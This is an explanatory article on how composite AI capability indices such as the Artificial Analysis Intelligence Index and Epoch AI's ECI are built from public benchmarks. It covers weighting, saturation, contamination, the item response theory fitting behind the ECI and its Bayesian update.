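# Composite AI capability indices built from public benchmarks

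## What is a composite capability index, and why build one from public benchmarks?

A composite capability index is a single number that summarizes how capable an AI model is, calculated from its scores on many tests. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Two prominent indices are the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ECI scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

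A composite index is built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to test AI models. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. That share is much easier to understand than a composite score of "174", so there needs to be a good reason to combine about forty benchmarks into one abstract number.

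### What a single benchmark misses

Each benchmark covers a narrow skill, and a model can rank differently from one skill to the next. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, that several Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall level predicted, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

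A benchmark also has a limited range. Bad and terrible models all score near 0%, good and excellent ones all score near 100%, and the test separates only those in between. In data from Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B and the May 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 82% on GSM8K. On OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder test that imitates a difficult American high-school math competition, they scored 3% and 4%. An early version of the ECI, from late 2025, put the two models at about 116 and 122, a gap almost a third as wide as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Their results diverged on other benchmarks, which let the index estimate a difference that neither math test could show, though the estimate could be off.

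A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI, 2026) found that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. The best models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be difficult for AI.

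In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the spread between the best and fifth-best scores on each of 60 language benchmarks with the statistical noise in those scores. On 29 of the 60, the spread was so small that they rated saturation high or very high. This count is rough. It depends only on the spread, so it includes benchmarks on which the top models cluster at a low score and still have room to improve. The researchers also reduced the question counts to keep very large tests from dominating, so a test with 10,000 questions entered the formula as if it had 100. When they used the full counts, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them kept the same saturation grade.

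The remaining problem is missing data. Testers have little reason to run a new model on an old test where it will get nearly everything right, or an old model on a new test where it will score zero. After dropping the models with the fewest results, Ho and colleagues had a dataset of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairings, about one in five, had a score. Two models from different years may have no benchmark in common.

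### The models, and how people test them

Frontier models are those that advance the state of the art when they are released. Developers train them in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for good outputs, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, among other things (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Benchmark scores are usually measured after both stages.

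Benchmark scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, settings and computing budget that a tester uses to get a model's best performance. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on OTIS Mock AIME without extended reasoning and 78% when it had up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to reason before answering. The early ECI listed the two settings separately, more than four points apart. People quoting a leaderboard tend to forget that a score applies to a model in a particular setup.

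Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions.

The time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is often cited alongside the indices. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours; models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Hours are easier to interpret than ECI points, but the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks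 and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The time horizon also has the range problem. In May 2026 METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. By November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

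### Two ways to merge the scores

A fixed-weight index, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, averages benchmark scores using weights chosen by its makers. They might count coding as a third of the total, run every model on every test, and take the weighted average. Anyone can follow the arithmetic and object to the weights if they think coding deserves less. But the method needs a full set of scores for each model, so when the makers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, they have to run the older models on the new one or lose the comparison with them.

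A latent-capability index, such as the ECI, can compare models even when some of their benchmark scores are missing. It assumes that each model has an underlying level of capability that can't be observed directly, and estimates that level from the pattern of scores across benchmarks. For example, in one Epoch AI table of three math benchmarks, Llama 2-70B, from 2023, has a score only on GSM8K, while GPT-5 has scores only on the two harder tests. They can be compared through the original GPT-4, which scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, one of the harder tests. Since OTIS Mock AIME is so much harder, GPT-5's 87% on it indicates far more capability than Llama 2-70B's 70% on GSM8K. With enough overlapping scores like GPT-4's, a statistical procedure can place all the models and benchmarks on one scale.

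That flexibility has drawbacks. The procedure estimates everything together, so a model's number can shift slightly when results for other models are added, even if its own results have not changed. The procedure also assumes that one number can describe a model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not literally true, but they adopted the assumption to see whether the simplest version would still be informative.

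The choice between the families depends mostly on the time span. A weighted average is simple and hard to misread, so it works well for ranking current models, which have all run the same tests. There is hardly any way to measure a trend over several years without estimating across gaps in the scores.

### Earlier attempts

People were combining benchmark scores well before either index existed. In 2022, researchers at Stanford launched HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which ran 30 models on a broad set of tests under uniform conditions. Its headline figure was the mean win rate, which is how often a model beat the other models, averaged over the tests. A model's win rate depends on which other models are included, so adding several weak models raises the win rates of the rest. A later HELM leaderboard, in 2025, switched to plain average scores.

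Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, opened its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. It ran the tests itself and ranked open models by their average score, at first on four benchmarks. Within about a year, the tests had become too easy and there were signs of contamination. Hugging Face replaced them with six harder benchmarks in 2024 and retired the leaderboard in 2025. A fixed-weight index is likely to need similar upkeep.

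On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley started in 2023, users type in a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like chess Elo ratings, so it can rank two models that have never been paired. In that respect it resembles the latent-capability indices, but its data are human preferences, and people may well prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. In March 2026 the best models of four companies were within 25 points of each other on the site, by then called Arena: Anthropic's at 1,503, xAI's at 1,495, Google's at 1,494 and OpenAI's at 1,481. By the usual Elo formula, Anthropic's model would be expected to beat OpenAI's about 53% of the time.

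Arena needs a constant supply of voters, while the ECI mostly reuses existing scores, so it costs very little money to produce. The ECI leaves out Elo-style ratings because its method needs scores with a minimum and a maximum.

### What "transparency" means here

A capability index is transparent if outsiders can calculate and check it using published or independently run tests, without the developer's cooperation. This meaning is narrower than transparency in AI generally, which can also refer to whether anyone understands a model's inner workings.

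The ECI comes fairly close to this. Epoch AI publishes the code and lets anyone reuse its data, and the calculation in the 2025 paper took a few seconds. Skeptical readers can therefore recompute the index, which is especially important because Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, funded that paper and employed two of its five authors. Epoch AI has full rights over the index itself.

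The input scores are harder to check. Some come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this by including scores from its own tests and independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not they flatter the developer. Benchmarks also have to trade openness against protection from contamination. Most problems in FrontierMath, a very hard math benchmark, are private for this reason, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

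Developers also volunteer figures of their own. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic disclosed how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. These figures may well be more revealing than any benchmark average. Unlike an index built from public benchmarks, though, they can't be calculated by anyone outside the company. Anthropic invites independent evaluators in to supervise the disclosure, but this arrangement lasts only as long as the company agrees to it.

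### Who uses an index, and for what

The public and the journalists who write for it mostly want to know who is ahead and whether progress is speeding up. A single number per model suits both questions, as long as readers don't make much of a gap of a point or two.

Ho and colleagues studied why scores rise by combining their capability estimates with data on training, to separate the effect of more computing power from that of better methods. They also simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and found that they could detect it from the scores within two to three months. A single benchmark that saturates quickly could not provide such early warning.

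Governments need to decide whether a model is capable enough for special rules to apply. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which defines general-purpose models with systemic risk, lists benchmarks among the tools for making that decision. In slides on their study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) point out that regulation needs stable instruments, while benchmarks become less able to distinguish between models over time. An index remains useful after its individual benchmarks stop being so, but a legal threshold would still need a fixed version of the index, because the scores change whenever its makers re-fit the scale.

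A general index is least useful to buyers, who want to know which model will do their particular job at an acceptable price. Epoch AI itself warns that a highly specialized model can get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field. A hospital that needs summaries of patient notes can use an index to draw up a shortlist, but it then has to try the candidates on its own notes.

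## How does an index with fixed weights work?

The makers of a fixed-weight index choose some benchmarks, run every model on them in the same way, convert the results to a common range, multiply each by a weight and add them up. Disagreements are mostly about the choices made before the arithmetic. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a good example because the firm documents most of its method. The settings and weights below are the ones Artificial Analysis gives for version 5.0.1, from November 2026. The index had reached version 5.0.2 by early December.

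### Choosing and running the benchmarks

The index has four categories and nine benchmarks. "Private" means that the questions or the answers are secret.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Runs per task | Private | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce spreadsheets, slides and memos from large sets of business files | 91 | 1 | Yes | 15% |
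| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete office workflows across simulated apps | 657 | 1 | Yes | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | No | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept the result | 132 | 3 | Yes | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical work through a command line | 66 | 3 | No | 10% |
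| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research workflows through a command line | 70 | 3 | No | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | Yes | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions, or admit to not knowing | 3,000 | 1 | Yes | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level exam questions | 1,000 | 1 | No | 10% |

Private benchmarks carry 60% of the weight, up from 20% in June 2026. The firm has been raising their share to make the index harder to game.

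Artificial Analysis runs all the tests itself, so it avoids the missing scores that affect other indices. It gives models instructions without worked examples and uses standard settings for randomness and output length, with some adjustments for developers' recommendations. For tasks that need many steps, each benchmark gives every model the same tools and the same step limit, often 500.

Other AI models grade much of the work. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce the risk that a judge favors models from its own family. Changing the judges can change the scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded several of its graders and one benchmark in August, scores rose slightly, although the models were the same.

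Models are tested the same way within this index, but not necessarily elsewhere. Surge AI, the data company that created GDP.pdf, gives models the original file. Artificial Analysis gives them extracted text and page images and uses a different judge, so the two sets of GDP.pdf scores are not comparable.

The protocol also does not fix how much a model reasons before answering. Many models have effort settings that control this. In the results for version 5.0, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. The ranking lists the two settings as separate entries.

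### Putting the scores on a common range

Most of the benchmarks already produce a percentage, so this step looks like a formality. But the percentage depends on what the makers count.

Artificial Analysis leaves out the 30 of CritPt v2's 70 problems that seven leading models solved on every attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 gets 61% on the other 40. If it also solves the omitted 30 every time, it would score about 78% on the full set. Partial credit makes a similar difference on AutomationBench-AA. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% in September 2026 with credit for each completed objective, but it finished only 41.6% of the workflows without a miss or a violation, as Artificial Analysis reported with version 4.3.

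AA-Omniscience enters the index as two numbers. Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, has a weight of 10%. The non-hallucination rate has a weight of 5% and is the share of the remaining questions on which the model avoids giving a wrong answer, usually by admitting that it doesn't know. The choice of how to combine the two is subjective, and it can change which model ranks higher. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI (Ng is an investor in Artificial Analysis), reported that in January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a non-hallucination rate of 12%, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% and 42%. Gemini led by 13 to 10 on the benchmark's own net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, but Claude leads by about 43 to 40 with the index's two-to-one weighting.

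AA-Briefcase needs a real conversion, because its result is an Elo rating, like those on Arena. Here AI judges do the voting, and each model's results on a pass/fail checklist also count. Artificial Analysis fixes GPT-5.5 at medium effort at 1,000 and converts every other rating with this formula:

component score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Claude Sonnet 5.5, the leader in October with 1,812, therefore gets 0.656, or 65.6 on a scale of 100.

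Elo ratings are relative, so the comparisons added with each new model can slightly shift every model's rating. If the index used live ratings, a model's total could change just because a competitor released a new model. To prevent that, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, though the rating on the benchmark's own page can still change. The drawback is that models added in different months have ratings from slightly different calculations. This probably matters little, because the margin of error for the leading models in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranking is about 10 rating points either way, or less than a tenth of a point in the total.

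### Weighting and adding

Raschka (2026), an AI researcher who keeps a gallery of model designs, calculated category scores for Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral. On November 2, 2026, it had 40.6 in Knowledge Work, 18.9 in Coding, 13.0 in Science and 31.7 in General. Each category counts for a quarter:

0.25 × 40.6 + 0.25 × 18.9 + 0.25 × 13.0 + 0.25 × 31.7 = 26.05

The official total was 26.0. Raschka notes that the gallery's total can differ slightly from the official one because of rounding and because the gallery uses the live AA-Briefcase rating instead of the frozen one.

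Suppose a hypothetical rival scores 31, 27, 20 and 29, which makes it weaker than Mistral Large 4 in Knowledge Work and General but stronger in Coding and Science. With equal weights, the rival ranks higher. But until October 2026, the index gave 30% each to the categories that roughly correspond to Knowledge Work and General, and 20% each to Coding and Science, which would rank Mistral Large 4 higher.

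| | Knowledge Work | Coding | Science | General | Equal weights | 30/20/20/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 40.6 | 18.9 | 13.0 | 31.7 | 26.1 | **28.1** |
| Invented rival | 31 | 27 | 20 | 29 | **26.8** | 27.4 |

The order of the top models is just as sensitive to the weights. In the first results for version 5.0, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, but Astra led in Science by roughly 67 to 60. Someone who mainly wants a research assistant could reasonably give Science half the weight and split the rest equally among the other three categories. Astra would then lead by about 60 to 59, though this is approximate because its CritPt score comes from a different effort setting than its total.

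A weighted average also lets a strength make up for a weakness. Mistral Large 4's 13.0 in Science lowers its average no more than a similar shortfall in any other area would. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalizes uneven scores. Under it, Mistral Large 4 would get 23.7 and the more even rival 26.4.

The stated weights are a poor guide to how much each benchmark affects the ranking, because the spread of scores also matters. A benchmark on which all models score about the same hardly affects the order, whatever its weight, while one with a wide spread can dominate. In the October results, Claude Opus 5.5 was 12 points ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. HLE-Diamond contributed about 3.1 points of that gap and Terminal-Bench-Science about 3.8, so the two benchmarks accounted for more than half of it with only a quarter of the total weight.

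### Where the weights come from

Artificial Analysis explains its weights only in general terms. In June 2026, with version 4.1, it shifted weight toward agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, it gave realism and resistance to gaming as reasons for version 4.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These aims are sensible, but they don't explain why FrontierCode gets 15% and Terminal-Bench 10%. They also allow large changes in weight. GDPval-AA, a test of office work, had the largest weight in June, at 20%. Its weight fell to 10% in September, and it was no longer in the index by the end of October.

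Artificial Analysis uses a clearer principle for its six indexes for particular professions, which include law, finance and healthcare. It weights each capability by how often it comes up in the field's real tasks. The list of tasks resembles O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation. Legal knowledge counts for 30% of the legal index, while the use of business apps counts for 5% of that index and 35% of the one for strategy and operations.

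This is an improvement because someone who disagrees can argue about how lawyers spend their time instead of which test seems important. But frequency is only one possible standard. Checking for a dangerous drug interaction may take little of a doctor's day and still matter more than most of the paperwork. The weights are also all multiples of five, so judgment presumably plays a part.

A bigger problem is that the tests often don't match the profession. AA-Briefcase makes up a quarter of the weight in both the legal and the healthcare index, where it represents tasks such as drafting legal documents and managing pharmacy workflows. But its four projects cover data science, product management, banking operations and strategy in heavy industry.

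### Averages and win rates

The mean win rate, HELM's original method, doesn't require putting scores on a common range, because it counts only whether one model beats another on each benchmark. A benchmark with widely spread scores therefore can't dominate the index, and no one has to decide how many percentage points equal one Elo point.

The price is that the order of two models can depend on a third. Take three invented models and five tests:

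| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 52 | 42 | 30 | 40 | 45.2 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 52.0 |
| Model C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 36.0 |

With only A and B in the ranking, A wins three of the five tests, so A has a win rate of 60% and B has 40%. When C is added, A beats C on the first three tests and B beats C on all five. A now has six wins in ten comparisons (60%) and B has seven (70%), so B overtakes A although neither model's scores have changed.

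B has the higher average from the start, and adding C doesn't change that. The averages differ from the first win rates because A wins by two points and B wins by twenty, and a win rate counts those wins equally. An average is better for a public ranking that gains new models every week. A win rate might suit a one-time comparison of a fixed group, especially if no one knows how to convert between the benchmarks' scales.

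### What a new version does

A new version usually replaces benchmarks that have saturated. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and GPT-5.2 scored 97% on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems. Artificial Analysis dropped both from version 4.0 of its index in January 2026, along with the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. It added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and the original CritPt. GPT-5.2 had the best score on CritPt, at under 12%. If a benchmark has a weight of 10%, replacing a score of 97 with a score of 12 lowers a model's total by 8.5 points. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the top score on the index fell from 73 to 50.

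Version 5.0, released on October 27, 2026, changed more than half of the index:

- FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science came in, at 15% each.
- GDPval-AA, the science coding test SciCode and the long-document test AA-LCR went out.
- HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, replaced Humanity's Last Exam. AA-Omniscience and CritPt got new question sets.
- The weight of GDP.pdf fell from 10% to 5%, and the four categories went back to equal weights.

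The new version affected models differently. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 53 on version 4.3 and 57 on version 5.0, so a new version does not always lower scores. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did much worse. Artificial Analysis put the best of them 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5.0. The 12-point figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its developer had not yet released for download. The best models already available for download were 26 points behind. A reader who saw only these gaps might conclude that open models had suddenly fallen behind.

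If someone joins the top published scores from different versions of the index into one line, the line can fall even while models improve. The blogger datamager, the source of the August 2025 figure, noticed that the best score had gone down over a year in which the models had clearly improved.

| Date | Version | Top score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2.x | 69 | GPT-5 |
| Late 2025 | 3.0 | 73 | GPT-5.2 |
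| January 2026 | 4.0 | 50 | GPT-5.2 |
| June 2026 | 4.1 | 60 | Claude Fable 5 |
| August 2026 | 4.1.1 | 63 | Claude Opus 5 |
| September 2026 | 4.3 | 53 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |
| October 2026 | 5.0 | 58 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The two drops on this chart come from harder tests, not worse AI. Claude Fable 5's score fell from 60 in June to 50 in September. A constant correction would not fix the line, because the change to version 5.0 raised Astra's score while widening the gap to the open models.

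The firm could solve this by running every old model on each new set of tests, but that is expensive, and developers withdraw old models. A task in version 5.0 costs about $10 on average for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. On November 2, 2026, 87 of the models in Raschka's gallery had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 of them had a total for version 5.0. That month, Globaia, which runs a public dashboard on AI, switched from the index to the ECI for its chart of progress since 2023.

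Artificial Analysis now offers a separate product for trends, the Progress Index, which it launched with version 5.0. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to compare models released years apart.

### Measured against the OECD's handbook

Statisticians have dealt with these problems for decades, mostly in indices that rank countries on things like innovation or competitiveness. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008. Among other things, it recommends that the makers of an index state what they are measuring, justify the weights, and test how much the results depend on their choices.

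Artificial Analysis says its index is meant to measure capability on tasks that reflect how people use AI today, mainly in English and through text. Some parts of the index don't fit that description. Few people use AI for research-level physics, and the non-hallucination rate arguably measures behavior rather than capability, since a model could improve it by declining to answer more often, without knowing anything new.

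The firm publishes its weights but explains them only briefly. It weights the four categories equally. The handbook treats equal weighting as a choice like any other and warns that it can hide the lack of a good reason. It also warns about counting the same thing twice. FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science all involve long sessions of writing and running code. Two of them are in the Coding category and one is in Science, and together they make up 40% of the index.

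The weakest point is the lack of published sensitivity tests. The announcements of versions 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 5.0 don't report how the ranking would change under other weights or without one of the benchmarks. Outsiders can run some of these tests themselves, as in the example with Opus 5.5 and Astra, because the firm publishes scores for each benchmark. A range next to each total would still help readers tell a one-point lead from a tie.

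Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to estimate how informative each benchmark is, so the ECI has no hand-set weights to justify. The index also comes with uncertainty estimates, which Barry (2026) made more statistically rigorous in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

A sensitivity test may show that the ranking of models is stable but miss changes in the distances between them. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated models' capabilities from their benchmark scores and used the results to calculate how fast the price of AI falls after adjusting for quality. The estimate was 0.73 log points a year, which means prices roughly halve each year. Zhu then removed the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings, but the estimated rate of price decline changed by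 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original figure. The price calculation depends on the distances between models, and removing those benchmarks had changed them.

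## How can models that took different tests be placed on one scale?

Schools face the same problem when students take different exams. A student who gets half of a hard exam right may know more than one who gets most of an easy exam right, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Item response theory (IRT) estimates the students' ability and the exams' difficulty together, relying on some students having taken both exams. The ECI does the same with AI models and benchmarks.

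### Capability, difficulty and slope

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula at the core of the index:

expected score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, which is its ECI. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, in the same units as capability, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

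A model's expected score is 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. For example, a model with an ECI of 145 should score about 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145. More capable models should score higher, and less capable ones lower.

The slope determines how fast the expected score rises around that point. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points if the slope is 0.21 and about 35 if it is 0.08. Ho and colleagues link the slope to how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a model that can solve one can solve most of them, so scores rise quickly once models reach that level. Scores rise more slowly on a benchmark that mixes easy and very hard tasks.

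The formula doesn't use a model's release date, developer or training compute, so any rise in capability over the years comes from the scores.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that every benchmark follows the same kind of S-curve. Stretching the upper end of the scale and bending the curves of the hard benchmarks to match would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that goes flat at 0% and 100%, and it fit the data about as well as the S-curve. The ranking of models is therefore better supported than the claim that two ten-point gains are equal.

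### How an old benchmark connects to a new one

The early ECI data from Epoch AI include scores on three math benchmarks: GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. No model in that table has a score on both GSM8K, the easiest, and FrontierMath, the hardest. The connection between them runs through OTIS Mock AIME. These five models show how it works:

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | Early ECI |
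|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | 54% | – | – | 114 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | – | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | – | 53% | – | 138 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | – | 77% | 11% | 140 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | – | 91% | 27% | 150 |

GPT-4o mini, one of the models that link GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, scored 91% on the first and 7% on the second. If we assume for illustration that both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2, the formula places the model about 12 points above GSM8K's difficulty and about 13 points below OTIS Mock AIME's. The two difficulties are therefore about 25 points apart.

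The full fit gave a similar distance, and it didn't require Falcon-180B and DeepSeek-R1 to take the same test. Falcon-180B got about half of GSM8K right and has an ECI of 114, while DeepSeek-R1 got about half of OTIS Mock AIME right and has an ECI of 138.

o3-mini and GPT-5 then connect OTIS Mock AIME to FrontierMath in the same way. Even the best model in the table got only 27% on FrontierMath, so the fit had to place that benchmark's difficulty above the ability of every model tested on it.

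The links between benchmarks can be unreliable. Only five models in the table have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and all of them scored above 80% on the first and below 10% on the second, where small differences in score correspond to large differences in capability. GPT-4 from March 2023 did about as well as GPT-4o mini on GSM8K but scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, compared with GPT-4o mini's 7%. With a slope of 0.2, those six percentage points correspond to ten ECI points. The index had 39 benchmarks at the time, so other links helped average out such chance differences.

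### The first version of the fit

Ho and colleagues estimated a capability for each of 179 models, and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores from which to estimate these 255 numbers, or only about five scores per number.

They used least squares, the standard way to fit a curve to data. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and calculates the scores that the formula predicts. It subtracts each prediction from the actual score, squares the difference and adds up the squares. Then it adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to reduce this total, and repeats the process until the total barely changes. Because the differences are squared, one miss of 20 percentage points counts as much as four misses of 10.

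The researchers also added regularization, a small penalty for extreme values. Without it, if every model scored 0% on a new benchmark, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would rise without limit, because the formula never predicts exactly 0% and a higher difficulty always fits slightly better. The penalty also pulls poorly measured values slightly toward the middle of the scale, which is usually an acceptable tradeoff.

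Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, most capability estimates stayed about the same, but more of them were implausibly high or low.

IRT normally uses the result on each question, but Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on a whole benchmark. Results for individual questions are often unavailable, so requiring them would have meant excluding many benchmarks.

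The weakest part of the first version was how it expressed uncertainty. The team set its error bars by shifting an estimate until the fit's total error grew by 5%. This shows which estimates are uncertain, but the 5% limit is arbitrary, so the bars don't give the probability that a model's true value lies inside them.

### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, so the scores can't determine where zero is. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scores can't determine the size of a point either.

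The makers of the index therefore have to set its zero point and unit by convention, much as the Celsius scale traditionally used the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Choosing a different reference benchmark changed the results only slightly.

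The ECI uses two anchor models instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This formula converts from the WinoGrande scale:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81)

GPT-4 from March 2023 had a capability of 1.60 in the paper, which converts to an ECI of 125. Epoch AI fit the early ECI to slightly different data and got 125.7 for the same model.

The scale's zero is arbitrary, so GPT-5's score of 150 does not make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130. The scale has no maximum and no built-in mark for human performance. Epoch AI says in its FAQ that it may revisit the anchors.

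Comparing the points with a more concrete measure can give them some meaning. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon has since become one of the ECI's inputs, so the two are no longer independent.

### What goes into the current fit

The index has grown since 2025. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports 59 benchmarks and 264 models with an ECI score. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and gets scores for the other 14 from developers. Most of those 14 are old tests, such as GSM8K and WinoGrande, which the index needs to connect early models to recent ones. The index leaves out models from before 2023 because too few scores exist for them.

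Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts the scores so that 0% and 100% mean roughly the same thing on every benchmark. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model can get 25% by guessing. Epoch AI counts that as zero, so a raw score of 70% becomes 60%.

It also corrects for faulty questions when their number is known. The first version of FrontierMath turned out to have errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, its easier levels. The best possible score was therefore about 57%, which now counts as 100%. GPT-5's 27% in the early data would become about 47%, which would put the benchmark's difficulty at about GPT-5's level rather than far above it.

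If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for instance at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI takes the highest. This suits the aim of measuring the most a model can do. But the best setting can differ between benchmarks, so an ECI score may not describe any single setup a user could choose. Models with more test runs also have more chances of a lucky high score.

To get an ECI score, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% after these adjustments. Under an older rule, any four scores were enough. But four scores of 99% show only that a model is far above the difficulty of those benchmarks, with little indication of how far. Models that qualify under the new rule keep all their scores, including those near 0% and 100%.

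### The Bayesian version

Barry and Emilia Álvarez, also of Epoch AI, published the current method on November 4, 2026. It keeps the S-curve formula but replaces least squares with Bayesian statistics, which starts from explicit assumptions about the unknown numbers and updates them with the data.

The result is a large collection of solutions, called draws. Each draw contains a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark, and draws that fit the scores better appear more often. A model's published ECI is its average capability across the draws. Its 90% credible interval is the range that remains after removing the lowest 5% and highest 5% of those capability values. If the assumptions hold, there is a 90% chance that the model's capability lies in that range.

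The draws also allow a direct comparison of two models, by counting how often one scores higher than the other. This is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap, because some errors affect both models. For example, if a benchmark is harder than estimated, all the models that did well on it should score higher, but the gaps between them may hardly change.

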